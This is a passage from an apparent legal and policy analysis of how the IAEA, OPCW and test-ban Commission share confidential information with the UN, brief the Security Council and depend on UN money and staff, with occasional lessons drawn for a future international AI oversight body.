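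The same model allows the Board to report to the Council when the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, so such reports do not break the promise of confidentiality. A conflict would arise if the Council requested confidential information about a state that nobody had reported, because one treaty would require the Agency to provide the information and another would require it to keep the information confidential.

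The Council could point out that the IAEA had published Article IX in 1959, so governments knew about it when they signed their safeguards agreements. The state could answer that its safeguards agreement was the later and more specific promise, and that it had never signed the relationship agreement. The Council could settle the matter with a binding decision, though not with a mere request, because obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties.

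Under the model agreement, a state can also protect a facility design it considers especially sensitive more simply, by asking the Agency to examine the documents on the state's premises. The state does not have to send them to Vienna as long as inspectors can return to examine them again. The UN cannot obtain these documents from the Agency because the Agency does not hold them. An AI body could inspect companies' most valuable secrets in the same way.

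### How the OPCW's clause changed

Under the draft relationship agreement that the OPCW's Conference endorsed in July 1999, the OPCW had to supply information to the General Assembly and the Security Council on request, but only "in accordance with Article XIII". Under that article, only the OPCW could withhold information, and it alone judged whether its rules required it to. The Secretary-General had to follow the OPCW's rules in protecting any information he received.

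That last duty would have been unusual. The OPCW Preparatory Commission had described the draft confidentiality policy as dealing with the organization's own operations and its relationship with its members, but the 1999 text would also have applied it to the UN, which was not a member.

The Executive Council's text of 1 September 2000 reversed the order of precedence. Its new Article XIII makes the OPCW's right to withhold information "subject to" two paragraphs of Article II, including the one on requests from the General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW also had to accept the same right for the UN, and each organization now protects information under its own rules.

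| | IAEA, 1957 | OPCW draft, July 1999 | OPCW agreement, signed 2000 | Test-ban Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may withhold | Either organization | OPCW only | Either organization | Either organization |
| Whose requests take priority | Security Council | Nobody's | General Assembly and Security Council | United Nations |
| Limit on those requests | Needed for peace and security | Article XIII | "In accordance with the provisions of the Convention" | "In accordance with the provisions of the Treaty" |
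| How the UN must protect what it receives | Not specified | Under OPCW rules | Under its own rules | Must keep it confidential |

The UN probably asked for the change. The Executive Council adopted the new text in light of correspondence with the UN's Legal Counsel, which the OPCW had issued as a document two weeks earlier, on 18 August. The wording closely follows the UN's agreement with the test-ban Commission, signed that May. The UN also gained the most from the change. In 1998 one OPCW member had objected that an earlier draft delegated too much to the Security Council, so the members themselves are unlikely to have pressed for a text that strengthened the Security Council's claim. But the OPCW's account of the decision does not identify who proposed the new wording, and some of it may have come from the OPCW itself.

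### Whether the reference to the Convention restores the protection

The final text limits what the OPCW must give the UN on request. Article II.3 requires it to supply information "within its competence and in accordance with the provisions of the Convention". Article II.1, the other paragraph that takes priority over confidentiality, likewise requires the two organizations to cooperate in accordance with their founding treaties.

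This brings back many of the OPCW's secrecy rules, because the Chemical Weapons Convention includes a Confidentiality Annex, and any reference to the Convention covers its annexes. The annex allows the OPCW to release information in three ways:

- It may release general information on how the Convention is working, in line with decisions of the Conference or the Executive Council.
- It may release any information if the state concerned expressly consents.
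- It may release confidential information through procedures approved by the Conference, in strict conformity with the needs of the Convention.

If the General Assembly asked for the output of every factory making a certain chemical, to use in an economic study, the OPCW could refuse because the study would not serve the Chemical Weapons Convention and the states concerned might not consent. If the Security Council asked for laboratory results from a suspected chemical attack, a refusal would be much harder to justify, because the Convention requires OPCW members to send the UN "relevant information and conclusions" in the gravest cases.

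UN lawyers would have two good arguments for a broader duty to disclose. The first is that the words "subject to" must have some effect, and they would have very little if the OPCW's secrecy rules always prevailed. The second is based on Article VII.3, on information for the International Court of Justice, which names both the Confidentiality Annex and the OPCW's separate confidentiality policy in the version the UN General Assembly approved. Article II.3 names neither, so they could argue that the negotiators deliberately left them out.

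The second argument is weak when applied to the annex, because the annex is part of the Convention. The policy is not part of the Convention, so the argument is stronger there. If OPCW members adopted a policy stricter than the annex requires, the UN could reply that Article II.3 obliges the OPCW to follow only the Convention.

The OPCW also lost some control over how to interpret the rules. Under the 1999 draft, it decided for itself whether it had to keep something secret. Article XIII of the final text still lets it decide this, but is subject to Article II.3, which does not specify who decides whether a request accords with the Convention. If the two organizations disagreed, the OPCW could not ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, because the agreement does not let it ask about its relationship with the UN. The General Assembly and the Security Council could, since the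 Charter lets them seek the Court's opinion on any legal question.

The reference to the Convention thus restores most of the protection for inspected states, but the OPCW no longer makes the final decision on how far that protection extends. In practice, the OPCW would still have the documents, and neither the Assembly nor the Secretary-General could seize them, though a binding Security Council decision would be harder to resist.

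The annex gives states little help after a leak. A special commission considers disputes in which a state accuses the OPCW of a breach, and the Director-General can discipline staff. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its employees, so a company could not claim its losses from the OPCW if an employee leaked its formula to a competitor. Companies therefore have a strong reason to care who receives their information.

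### The test-ban Commission and the UN's duty of secrecy

Of the three agreements, the test-ban Commission's gives the widest range of UN requests priority over confidentiality. Its confidentiality clause is subject to Article II.3, which does not limit requests to particular UN organs. But the Commission must answer them in accordance with the test-ban treaty, which has its own confidentiality rules.

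In return, the agreement approved by the UN General Assembly requires the UN to "preserve the confidential character" of any confidential information the Commission supplies. The OPCW agreement requires only "appropriate protection" under the UN's own policies, which the UN can change. The IAEA agreement recognizes that either side may need to limit access to confidential material but does not oblige the UN to limit it.

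Even the Commission's version does not specify who inside the UN may read the information. The Secretariat could circulate a document marked "confidential" to all fifteen members of the Security Council and argue that it had kept its promise. An inspected state would want a list of permitted readers and a ban on passing the document to national intelligence services.

The Commission has needed such protection less because it already shares its monitoring data with every signatory. The permanent organization would need it far more because its inspectors could enter military sites.

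### Ordinary documents and requested studies

Most exchanges between the UN and these bodies involve published reports and statistics. The IAEA agreement calls for the "fullest and promptest exchange" of appropriate information and documents. The Agency must also supply special studies or information that the UN requests, but only "to the extent practicable" and in conformity with its Statute. In May 1957 the committee removed the word "surveys" from this duty because it was redundant. To match the Agency's duty, it also required the UN to send studies to the Agency only "upon request".

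The OPCW agreement covers special reports and studies in its paragraph on public information. The test-ban agreement also makes requested studies subject to its article on costs, so the two sides can settle who pays before the work begins.

None of these provisions overrides confidentiality. The OPCW could decline to write a study for the UN if the study would reveal a company's trade secrets, since only Articles II.1 and II.3 override its right to withhold information. The IAEA could also decline, unless the request came from the Security Council under Article IX.

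The distinction is less secure for the test-ban Commission. A UN department that failed to get information for an ordinary study could ask again, claiming to need it for its responsibilities under the Charter. The IAEA's agreement avoids this problem by giving priority only to the Security Council.

### Reports on Iran, and the complaints about leaks

In July 2006 the Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to report in parallel to the IAEA's Board and to the Council on Iran's uranium enrichment. Later resolutions, including the one that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, used the same arrangement. The Board does not approve these reports first, so its members cannot remove sensitive details before the Council reads them.

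Journalists have often obtained the reports soon after the IAEA distributed them. In notes to IAEA members, Iran complained that the reports contained confidential technical details from inspections, and that releasing these details broke its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's defenders can reply that governments need figures on centrifuges and enriched uranium to judge whether Iran is complying.

The leaks do not show that sending reports to the UN is especially risky. All 35 governments on the Board receive the same reports, and the Council's five permanent members regularly sit on the Board. A journalist's copy could have come from either body, so ending the reports to the UN would probably not have stopped the leaks. Less detailed reports would have protected Iran's information better but made the Agency's conclusions harder to check.

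### Syria, Iraq and the lack of a public refusal

Both the OPCW and the UN backed the monthly reports on Syria's chemical weapons, so there was no conflict over whether to send them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2020) traces the reports to an Executive Council decision of 27 September 2013 and to Security Council resolution 2118, adopted the same day.

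The Security Council asked for more sensitive material in 2015, when it created the joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Resolution 2235 asked the OPCW's fact-finding mission to give the investigators full access to its evidence, including medical records and recordings of interviews. A leak of such material could endanger witnesses. The UN's legal yearbook for 2015 lists a supplementary arrangement with the OPCW on carrying out the resolution. The relationship agreement lets the heads of the two organizations make such arrangements, so they can agree on special rules for one case without amending the agreement itself.

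In June 2018 the OPCW's Conference also told the staff to give information to a body that the General Assembly had set up to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. That body therefore had the backing of OPCW members and did not have to rely on Article II.3 alone.

There seems to be no public case in which any of the three bodies formally refused a UN request on grounds of confidentiality. This is only weak evidence that the clauses work, because officials can agree informally on what the UN will ask for, and an organization that wants to avoid a dispute can send a summary instead.

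The Security Council might not give all its members the same access to secret information. In December 2002 Iraq sent UN inspectors and the IAEA a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes, as the Council had demanded. The five permanent members received complete copies. The ten elected members had to wait for a version without the details that could help someone build a weapon, and Syria, then one of the ten, protested. The elected members therefore had less evidence than the permanent five for judging Iraq's honesty. If a verification body wants every Council member to work from the same evidence, its staff will have to prepare a version that all fifteen can safely read.

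## Whether the head of the body may speak to the UN without permission

The UN can also learn what inspectors have found by questioning the head of their organization. All three relationship agreements allow this through reciprocal representation, which lets the head of each organization attend the other's meetings without a vote. The agreements differ on how freely the head of the inspecting organization may address the Security Council.

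### What the three texts allow

The UN Secretary-General has easier access to the three bodies than their heads have to the UN. The Secretary-General or a representative may attend the main meetings of all three, including those of the IAEA's Board of Governors and the OPCW's Executive Council, and may take part when a subject concerns the UN.

The heads of the three bodies may attend plenary meetings of the General Assembly for consultation and take part in its committees. The heads of the IAEA and OPCW may also take part in meetings of the Economic and Social Council, but the head of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission needs an invitation. All three need an invitation to attend the Security Council.

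An invitation to address the Security Council is a procedural matter, so it needs nine votes and no permanent member can veto it. On 5 October 2020, Russia wanted the Council to hear José Bustani, the OPCW's former Director-General, about a chemical attack in Syria. Only three of the fifteen members voted to hear him, and Russia's ambassador read out his statement instead.

The OPCW's agreement adds a second condition. Under Article V.2 of the text that the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, the Director-General gives the Security Council information "as duly mandated by the Executive Council". The article does not specify whether each briefing needs its own mandate or one standing mandate is enough. It sets no such condition for the Assembly's committees, so the Director-General may tell a committee of all UN members something he may not tell the Security Council without a mandate.

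The condition also fits awkwardly with Article II.3, which obliges the OPCW to give the Security Council the information it needs on request. If the Executive Council refused a mandate, the Director-General could not brief the Security Council, but the OPCW would still have to provide the requested information, presumably in writing.

The IAEA's agreement requires no mandate for its head to speak to the UN, but the IAEA Statute places the Director General under the authority and control of the Board, which could order him not to. He may therefore speak unless a majority of the Board stops him, while the OPCW's head may speak only if two-thirds of the Executive Council agree. When governments are divided, only the IAEA's head can brief the Security Council.

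A head who has not been invited to speak has one other option, a written statement. Each agreement requires the UN Secretariat to distribute the body's written statements to every member of the appropriate UN organ. The OPCW's agreement does not repeat the mandate requirement for written statements, but governments could dispute whether a statement they had not approved came from the OPCW or only from its head.

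### The podium dispute of 1999

Before it had a relationship agreement with the UN, the OPCW had no treaty right to take part even in the General Assembly's committees. In October 1999 the First Committee was due to hear from the OPCW's Director-General, Bustani, but he was not allowed to speak from the podium. He complained in *Statement by José Mauricio Bustani, Director-General of the OPCW* (Bustani 1999), dated 19 October, that the UN extended this "basic courtesy" to the heads of other organizations in other committees.

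He blamed the UN Secretariat and its legal advisers. As he understood it, they had warned that some Committee members might object, although most of the Committee also belonged to the OPCW. He apparently stayed away, and offered to come back once the OPCW received "the recognition and the place it deserves". He also appealed to Secretary-General Kofi Annan to help conclude the relationship agreement.

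The rest of the statement shows why a government might prefer a head who needs permission. Bustani criticized the United States by name for failing to declare its chemical industry. He said that, as a result, other countries' plants were undergoing all the inspections, and their governments would not accept this for another year.

The agreement signed a year later would have settled only part of the dispute, because it gives the Director-General a right to take part in the Committee's meetings but does not mention the podium.

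### Briefings to the Security Council

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, briefed the UN Security Council on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003, as the United States and the United Kingdom prepared to invade Iraq. On 7 March he said that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Both governments had cited Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in their case against Iraq, and both sat on the IAEA's Board. The briefing put the inspectors' findings on record before the war, which began less than two weeks later.

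Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, briefed the Security Council on 4 March 2022, hours after fighting caused a fire at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. He briefed it on the subject several more times, including on 6 September 2022, 30 May 2023 and 15 April 2024. In May 2023 he set out five principles for protecting the plant, including that nobody should fire at it or from it. Russia, whose forces occupied the plant, could not veto his appearances.

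Grossi briefed the Council on 13, 20 and 22 June 2025, during the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. On 20 June he warned that a direct hit on the working reactor at Bushehr could release a large amount of radioactivity. On 22 June he said that nobody, including the IAEA, could yet assess the underground damage at the Fordow enrichment plant.

At a Council meeting that December, Iran's ambassador called Grossi unfit to be Secretary-General because he had not condemned the strikes, according to *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025). If the head of a body does not need a mandate from member governments to speak, he or she cannot blame them for his or her silence.

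The UN's disarmament chief has usually presented the OPCW's monthly reports on Syria to the Security Council. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, appeared less often. He briefed the Council on 11 December 2020 and 3 June 2021, and on 7 February 2023, after his investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

There seems to be no public case in which the Executive Council refused the Director-General a mandate to brief the Security Council. But Syria was a weak test of the rule, because OPCW governments had already ordered the staff to report on the country. The rule would matter more if the Director-General wanted to raise a new case that divided the Executive Council.

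The head of the nuclear test-ban Commission has had less contact with the Security Council. Robert Floyd briefed the Council as head on 27 September 2021, for the treaty's 25th anniversary. The Commission's agreement with the UN, like the IAEA's, does not require the head to have a mandate to give such a briefing.

### Bustani's removal and the tribunal's judgment

A right to speak to the UN does little for the head of an organisation if governments can dismiss them for using it. OPCW members had unanimously given Director-General José Bustani a second term, due to run until May 2005. In early 2002 the United States set out to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. Bustani and his supporters believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have required Iraq to accept OPCW inspections, which might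 have weakened the American case for war.

In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in Bustani won 17 of the 28 votes it needed in the Executive Council. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of those voting for or against, so the abstentions did not count and the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 governments that took part.

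Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international organizations. In Judgment 2232 of 16 July 2003, the Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It held that a fixed term helps protect the independence of an organization's head, and that governments cannot end the term whenever they like. They may dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body. The Tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term, less anything he earned elsewhere, and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

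Bustani's protection came from his fixed-term appointment and the OPCW's acceptance of the Tribunal's jurisdiction, not from the OPCW's relationship agreement with the UN, which was already in force when the Conference dismissed him. That agreement only commits the two organizations to consult on terms of employment and to cooperate in exchanging staff. The IAEA's agreement comes slightly closer to such protection by committing the IAEA and the UN to cooperate on machinery for settling employment disputes, but it does not protect the Director General's term.

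The judgment came fifteen months after Bustani's dismissal. By then another Director-General was in office, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The judgment made such a dismissal more expensive and harder to defend, but it could not undo the effect on the OPCW.

A tribunal also offers little help to a head whose term runs out. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support and dropped its objection in June 2005. He kept his post because other governments backed him. A head who wants another term therefore has a reason to avoid offending governments.

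### Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General

The head of a body who hopes to become UN Secretary-General has a further reason to be cautious, because a candidate needs at least nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, for the post on 26 November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi*. The day before, the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council had asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest.

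Grossi said he had considered stepping aside from the IAEA while running for UN Secretary-General, but had to carry on because of the nature of his responsibilities, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). His rival Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica temporarily stepped aside as head of the UN's trade and development agency. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she argued that a conflict of interest can arise even without misuse of a post, because official travel and access to governments could also favour a candidate.

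A former UN official told PassBlue that if there were new trouble at Zaporizhzhia, Russia might tell Grossi to back off, and he would know that Russia could veto his candidacy. An acting head with no such ambition might resist more firmly. The official called this concern speculative. Sam Daws, who had worked in Annan's office, described Grossi as "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". Vesti.ru reported in October 2026 that Grossi had told a Russian news agency that he kept his independence at the IAEA and would do the same at the UN.

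It was not entirely clear that the request covered him, because the IAEA is a related organization, not a specialized agency, but Daws thought it probably did. In any case, the request only asked candidates to consider stepping aside, and the IAEA's relationship agreement has no rule on the subject.

Grossi's candidacy had not succeeded by the start of December 2026. Three permanent members apparently voted against him in the Council's ninth informal poll on 20 November, according to Reuters' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Goldberg (2026), in *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing*, still counted him among four serious contenders before the tenth poll on 30 November. Leaked results put three other candidates ahead of him in that poll, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*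 (2026).

Grynspan led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. The Council still had not chosen anyone when another candidate withdrew on 1 December, leaving seven in the race (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*).

Grossi's candidacy exposed his statements to suspicion even if they were accurate. Critics could read restraint towards Russia or the United States as a bid for votes, and the IAEA could not easily prove them wrong. The votes do not show whether the campaign affected his work, because the ballots are secret and a permanent member could have opposed him for reasons unrelated to the IAEA.

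### Whether the head should need a mandate

Speed is one reason to let the head speak without permission. Grossi briefed the Security Council on the day of the Zaporizhzhia fire, when it would have been hard to assemble governments and win a two-thirds vote. A head who doesn't need permission can also report facts that powerful members would rather keep quiet. If the IAEA's Board had needed a two-thirds majority, as the OPCW's Executive Council does, twelve of its 35 governments could have denied ElBaradei a mandate to brief the Security Council on Iraq.

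Supporters of requiring a mandate can answer that governments, not the head, are responsible for judging compliance. A hasty accusation before the Security Council could worsen a crisis, and an unscripted answer could reveal information an inspected state gave in confidence. A mandate can protect the head, who can tell an angry government that the members authorized the briefing. It also gives members some control over a head who is campaigning for another job.

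The arguments for requiring a mandate are stronger for accusations than for facts. The head must protect confidential information with or without a mandate, and a briefing on facts that every member has already received does not take any decision away from governments. If the head needed a mandate only to address the Security Council, journalists could also hear a warning before the Council did. At a press conference summarized in the United Nations' *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER*, Grossi called North Korea's nuclear programme "gigantic" and said that it had been overlooked.

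The head of an AI body might need to warn the Council within hours, for example if inspectors found that a dangerous model had been stolen from a data centre. If the head first needed a two-thirds vote, the state where the theft happened could use the delay to play it down. As with referrals, the founders could let the head report facts to the Council at once and require a vote only for accusations. They would need to protect the head's term of office in the founding treaty or the staff rules, because the existing bodies' relationship agreements do not protect it.

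## Whether shared money, staff and inspectors create dependence

An inspectorate is weak if another organization controls its money, travel or staff, even if its head can speak freely. The three relationship agreements have clauses on these matters and on access to the International Court of Justice. Most of these clauses do not create dependence, because the organization's work would continue if the UN did nothing. The clearest case of dependence was in Syria, where the OPCW and the UN ran a joint investigation that only the Security Council could extend.

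### Who pays for the inspectors

The IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban Commission all collect their regular budgets from their own members. These annual budgets are well over €400 million for the IAEA, roughly $130 million for the Commission and more than €80 million for the OPCW.

OPCW members divide costs according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership between the two organizations. The scale sets each country's share of the UN budget. The test-ban treaty has the same rule, according to the text carried by Nuke Watch. The IAEA Statute requires the agency's General Conference to follow the UN's principles for dividing costs. Because the UN General Assembly revises the scale every three years, it influences how members of these bodies divide costs, but it does not set the bodies' total budgets.

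Of the three bodies, only the IAEA must send its budget to the UN. Article XVI.3 of its relationship agreement lets the General Assembly make recommendations only on the budget's "administrative aspects". The United States had proposed a similar limit in a March 1956 paper to the UN, which would have confined any recommendations to the Agency's "administrative budget".

Limiting the Assembly's comments to administrative expenses protects the Agency less than it seems to, because the Statute counts staff pay and much of the cost of safeguards as administrative. The Assembly could therefore recommend cheaper inspections. But the Agency would not have to follow that advice, and its General Conference approves the budget whether or not the Assembly comments.

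The OPCW and the test-ban Commission promise only to follow the UN's standard financial practices as far as practicable. The UN may arrange studies of financial questions that concern them, but neither body has to submit its budget for comment.

A large member that stops paying threatens all three bodies more than the UN does. Orakhelashvili notes that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years' contributions. A state whose annual contribution is a fifth of the budget could therefore withhold it for more than a year and still vote on what the inspectors do.

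### The UN's cash crisis and UN80

In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative, a programme to reduce costs, review old mandates and consider merging UN bodies. At the end of that year, governments owed the UN about $1.6 billion. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and cut more than 2,500 posts.

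These decisions did not cut the three verification bodies' budgets, because the General Assembly does not set those budgets. But the bodies rely on the same large contributors as the UN. The United States and China together account for about 42 per cent of the UN scale of assessments, and a government that is late in paying the UN may also be late in paying the verification bodies.

The IAEA has the strongest duty to take part in reforms like UN80. Article XI of its agreement requires it to cooperate, in accordance with its Statute, in measures the UN recommends for coordinating their work. It also sits on the committee of UN agency heads, now called the Chief Executives Board.

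In May 1957 Bernardes, presenting the Agency's side, wanted this duty to cover only "appropriate" measures, which he said would protect the Agency's freedom of action. According to the United Nations, Bunche called the word meaningless because nobody had said who would decide what was appropriate. The American delegate suggested leaving the word out, and the final text omits it.

If the Assembly recommended that the IAEA buy its office equipment jointly with the UN, the Agency would have to cooperate as far as its Statute allowed. It would not have to hand over its safeguards work, which the Statute assigns to it. The OPCW and the test-ban Commission have promised less, since their agreements only recognize that coordination is necessary.

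The UN's cash crisis could do more harm to joint operations. In 2013 the UN used its own money to start a mission with the OPCW in Syria, which would be harder to do again when it is short of cash.

### Pay, pensions and travel documents

The IAEA and the UN agreed to develop common personnel standards "to the extent feasible", so that they do not compete for staff. They share a pension fund, and officials who move between them can keep their seniority and pension rights. The OPCW and the test-ban Commission agreed only to consult the UN about terms of employment "whenever necessary". The Commission joined the UN pension fund in 2019 anyway, while the OPCW still runs its own retirement fund.

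Shared employment terms make it easier for the IAEA to recruit people from the UN. But the General Assembly approves the common salary scale, so its decisions affect what the Agency pays. This does not stop inspections, but a long pay freeze could drive specialists away. An AI body would be more exposed, because its engineers could earn far more at the companies they inspected.

The OPCW and test-ban Commission agreements also say that staff exchanges must take nationality into account. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors, so the UN could not fill an OPCW inspector post with an official from a country outside the Convention.

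All three agreements let staff travel on a UN laissez-passer. Inspectors need it because they may have to travel at short notice to countries on bad terms with their own. An Indian inspector visiting a Pakistani chemical plant, for instance, can present a UN document as well as an Indian passport. The OPCW's agreement, which the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, says the arrangements for issuing the documents should take account of the special requirements of verification.

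Inspectors' right to enter a country or a factory comes from the founding treaty and the host state's own agreements, not from the UN travel document. If the UN stopped issuing the document, inspectors could travel on national passports, though they might face delays.

The IAEA has a further travel right that the other two lack. If a representative of an IAEA member needs to visit UN headquarters in New York on Agency business, the UN must invite that person. The United States, as host country, has agreed not to obstruct people whom the UN invites on official business, so the invitation could help an Iranian official, for example, to attend a meeting about inspections.

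The test-ban Commission buys much of its practical help from the UN Development Programme, which has offices in most developing countries. Their contract, the *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, dates from December 2000 and covers customs clearance, storage, local purchases and travel. The Commission decides what it needs and pays the full cost, including a share of overheads. Either side can end the contract on three months' notice, but work already under way continues until complete. The Commission can therefore change suppliers without renegotiating its relationship agreement.

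### Permission to ask the Court

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly authorize UN organs and specialized agencies to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions. The IAEA is neither, so in May 1957 the committee negotiating its agreement with the UN had to decide whether the Assembly could authorize it.

The UN's Legal Counsel, Constantin Stavropoulos, thought that giving the IAEA access to the Court by another route might amount to rewriting the Charter, and said nobody could predict how the Court would react. India agreed with him, but the Soviet delegate favoured access because of the Agency's close tie to the UN.

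The American delegate proposed that the Agency ask the Assembly for permission each time. Bernardes answered that if the Assembly could give permission in one case, it could give it for all future cases. Hammarskjöld objected that general permission went beyond the principles the Assembly had approved, and the committee asked the Secretariat for a new draft.

Bernardes largely got what he wanted. Under Article X, the UN must take "the necessary action" to enable the Agency's General Conference or Board of Governors to ask the Court about the Agency's work. The Assembly gave the IAEA a standing authorization on the day it approved the agreement, but the Agency appears never to have used it.

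The IAEA has standing authorization to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, but the Court could refuse a question that falls outside the agency's work. It refused on that ground in 1996, when the World Health Organization asked whether using nuclear weapons was legal.

The OPCW needs the UN General Assembly's permission each time it wants to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Its members might have wanted one in 2018, when Russia argued that they had no power to let OPCW staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks. A majority of UN members could have blocked the request. Russia's main objection was that the decision intruded on the Security Council's powers. The OPCW could not have asked the Court about this even with permission, because its agreement with the UN excludes questions about the relationship between the two organizations.

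Under the relationship agreement that the UN General Assembly approved in 2000, the Preparatory Commission for the CTBTO cannot request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. This matters little while the Commission cannot carry out inspections or judge breaches of the treaty. It would matter more to a preparatory body for an AI agreement if a company challenged the body's right to test monitoring equipment.

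### Inspectors on loan: the Ghouta investigation

The UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical attacks under a 1987 General Assembly resolution, which the Security Council endorsed in 1988. The UN has no standing force of chemical inspectors. Under Article II.2(c) of its agreement with the UN, the OPCW must therefore put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal, if he asks, when an attack involves a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention or territory that no member state controls. The OPCW's Executive Council does not vote on the request.

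In September 2012 the two organizations concluded a supplementary arrangement on how this would work. According to OPCW (2013), its aim was to make sure the staff were ready to respond. Syria was then outside the Convention and in a civil war, and the OPCW had already begun preparing for an operation there.

The first request came six months later, on 20 March 2013, when Syria asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate an alleged attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. He set up a mission the next day. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) lists 19 members, including 13 from the OPCW and five from the World Health Organization. Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, led the mission.

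The team assembled in The Hague on 2 April, but the UN and Syria could not agree on where it would be allowed to go, and it did not reach Damascus until 18 August. The UN could get inspectors through the relationship agreement, but the agreement gave it no power to make Syria admit them.

Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held suburban area near Damascus. Ban told the team to investigate that attack first. The United Nations (2013) reports that the inspectors spent seven and a half hours in the affected areas during short daily ceasefires. A sniper fired on their convoy on the first day. They took 30 environmental samples and collected blood, urine or hair from 34 patients.

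The team sealed and tracked its samples using OPCW procedures, and handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport on 31 August. Laboratories designated by the OPCW found sarin or related chemicals in most of the environmental samples. The report appeared on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. It concluded that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered the sarin, but did not identify who had fired them, because the mission's task was only to establish whether the alleged attacks had involved chemical weapons.

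By the strict definition, Article II.2(c) makes the OPCW dependent, since the Secretary-General can redirect some of its staff. But the loan of staff to inspect Syria was small, and the OPCW gained from it because it had no power of its own to inspect there. The agreement does not limit how many people the Secretary-General can request. If an AI body had only a few experts able to examine the most advanced models, lending them to the UN might halt its own inspections.

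The loan also gave the UN custody of the team's witness statements, photographs and medical records. Ban sent the report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. OPCW governments had no opportunity to change it first, although they do have that opportunity with the organization's annual report.

### The Joint Mission in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. An advance team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed turning this team into an OPCW–UN Joint Mission with about 100 staff in his *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2013), which he sent to the Security Council.

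The UN and the OPCW divided the work and costs of their joint mission in Syria. OPCW experts inspected the sites and verified the destruction of weapons and equipment. The UN arranged transport within Syria, communications and security, and dealt with opposition groups. Each organization paid its own staff and set up its own trust fund for donations. Sigrid Kaag, who headed the mission, reported to both UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the OPCW's Director-General.

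The OPCW still relied heavily on the UN. Its inspectors worked under UN security rules, which the two organizations had agreed in 2011, so UN security officials could delay a visit they considered too dangerous. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon also chose the head of the mission, although he had to consult the OPCW's Director-General. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* reports 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff at one point in the operation.

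*Exploring the UN and OPCW partnership in Syrian chemical weapons disarmament* (2019) draws on interviews with senior staff at both organizations and with government officials. It describes a relationship that began with hesitation and bureaucratic rivalry and became much closer after the Ghouta attack. Support from powerful governments and leadership by senior officials reduced this rivalry. Staff in Syria also had enough freedom to build trust with their counterparts and solve problems as they arose.

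A review for the OPCW, Trapp's *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (2015), supports part of this account. It drew on questionnaire responses from 54 current and former staff and interviews with 33. Trapp found that the earlier investigation had established working relations between the two organizations and improved their understanding of conditions in Syria. He criticized the OPCW's readiness, saying that sixteen years of routine inspections had left it with habits unsuited to an emergency and contingency plans it had never tested in practice.

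Both studies relied largely on people who had worked on a successful mission, and they may have overstated how much their cooperation contributed to its success. Governments clearly mattered too. *The Syrian chemical weapons disarmament process in context* (Makdisi and Pison Hindawi, 2017) found that Western states credited coercion for Syria's disarmament, while Syria and Russia stressed that Syria had consented. On either account, the partnership might have failed without the agreement between the United States and Russia.

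The Joint Mission ended on 30 September 2014, after ships had removed the chemical weapons materials that Syria had declared. The OPCW stayed to oversee the destruction of production sites and hired the UN Office for Project Services to provide logistics and security. Trapp reports that the change went smoothly. The OPCW still needed practical help from the UN, but its authority to inspect came from the Convention and did not end with the Joint Mission.

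### The investigation that ended without the Council's consent

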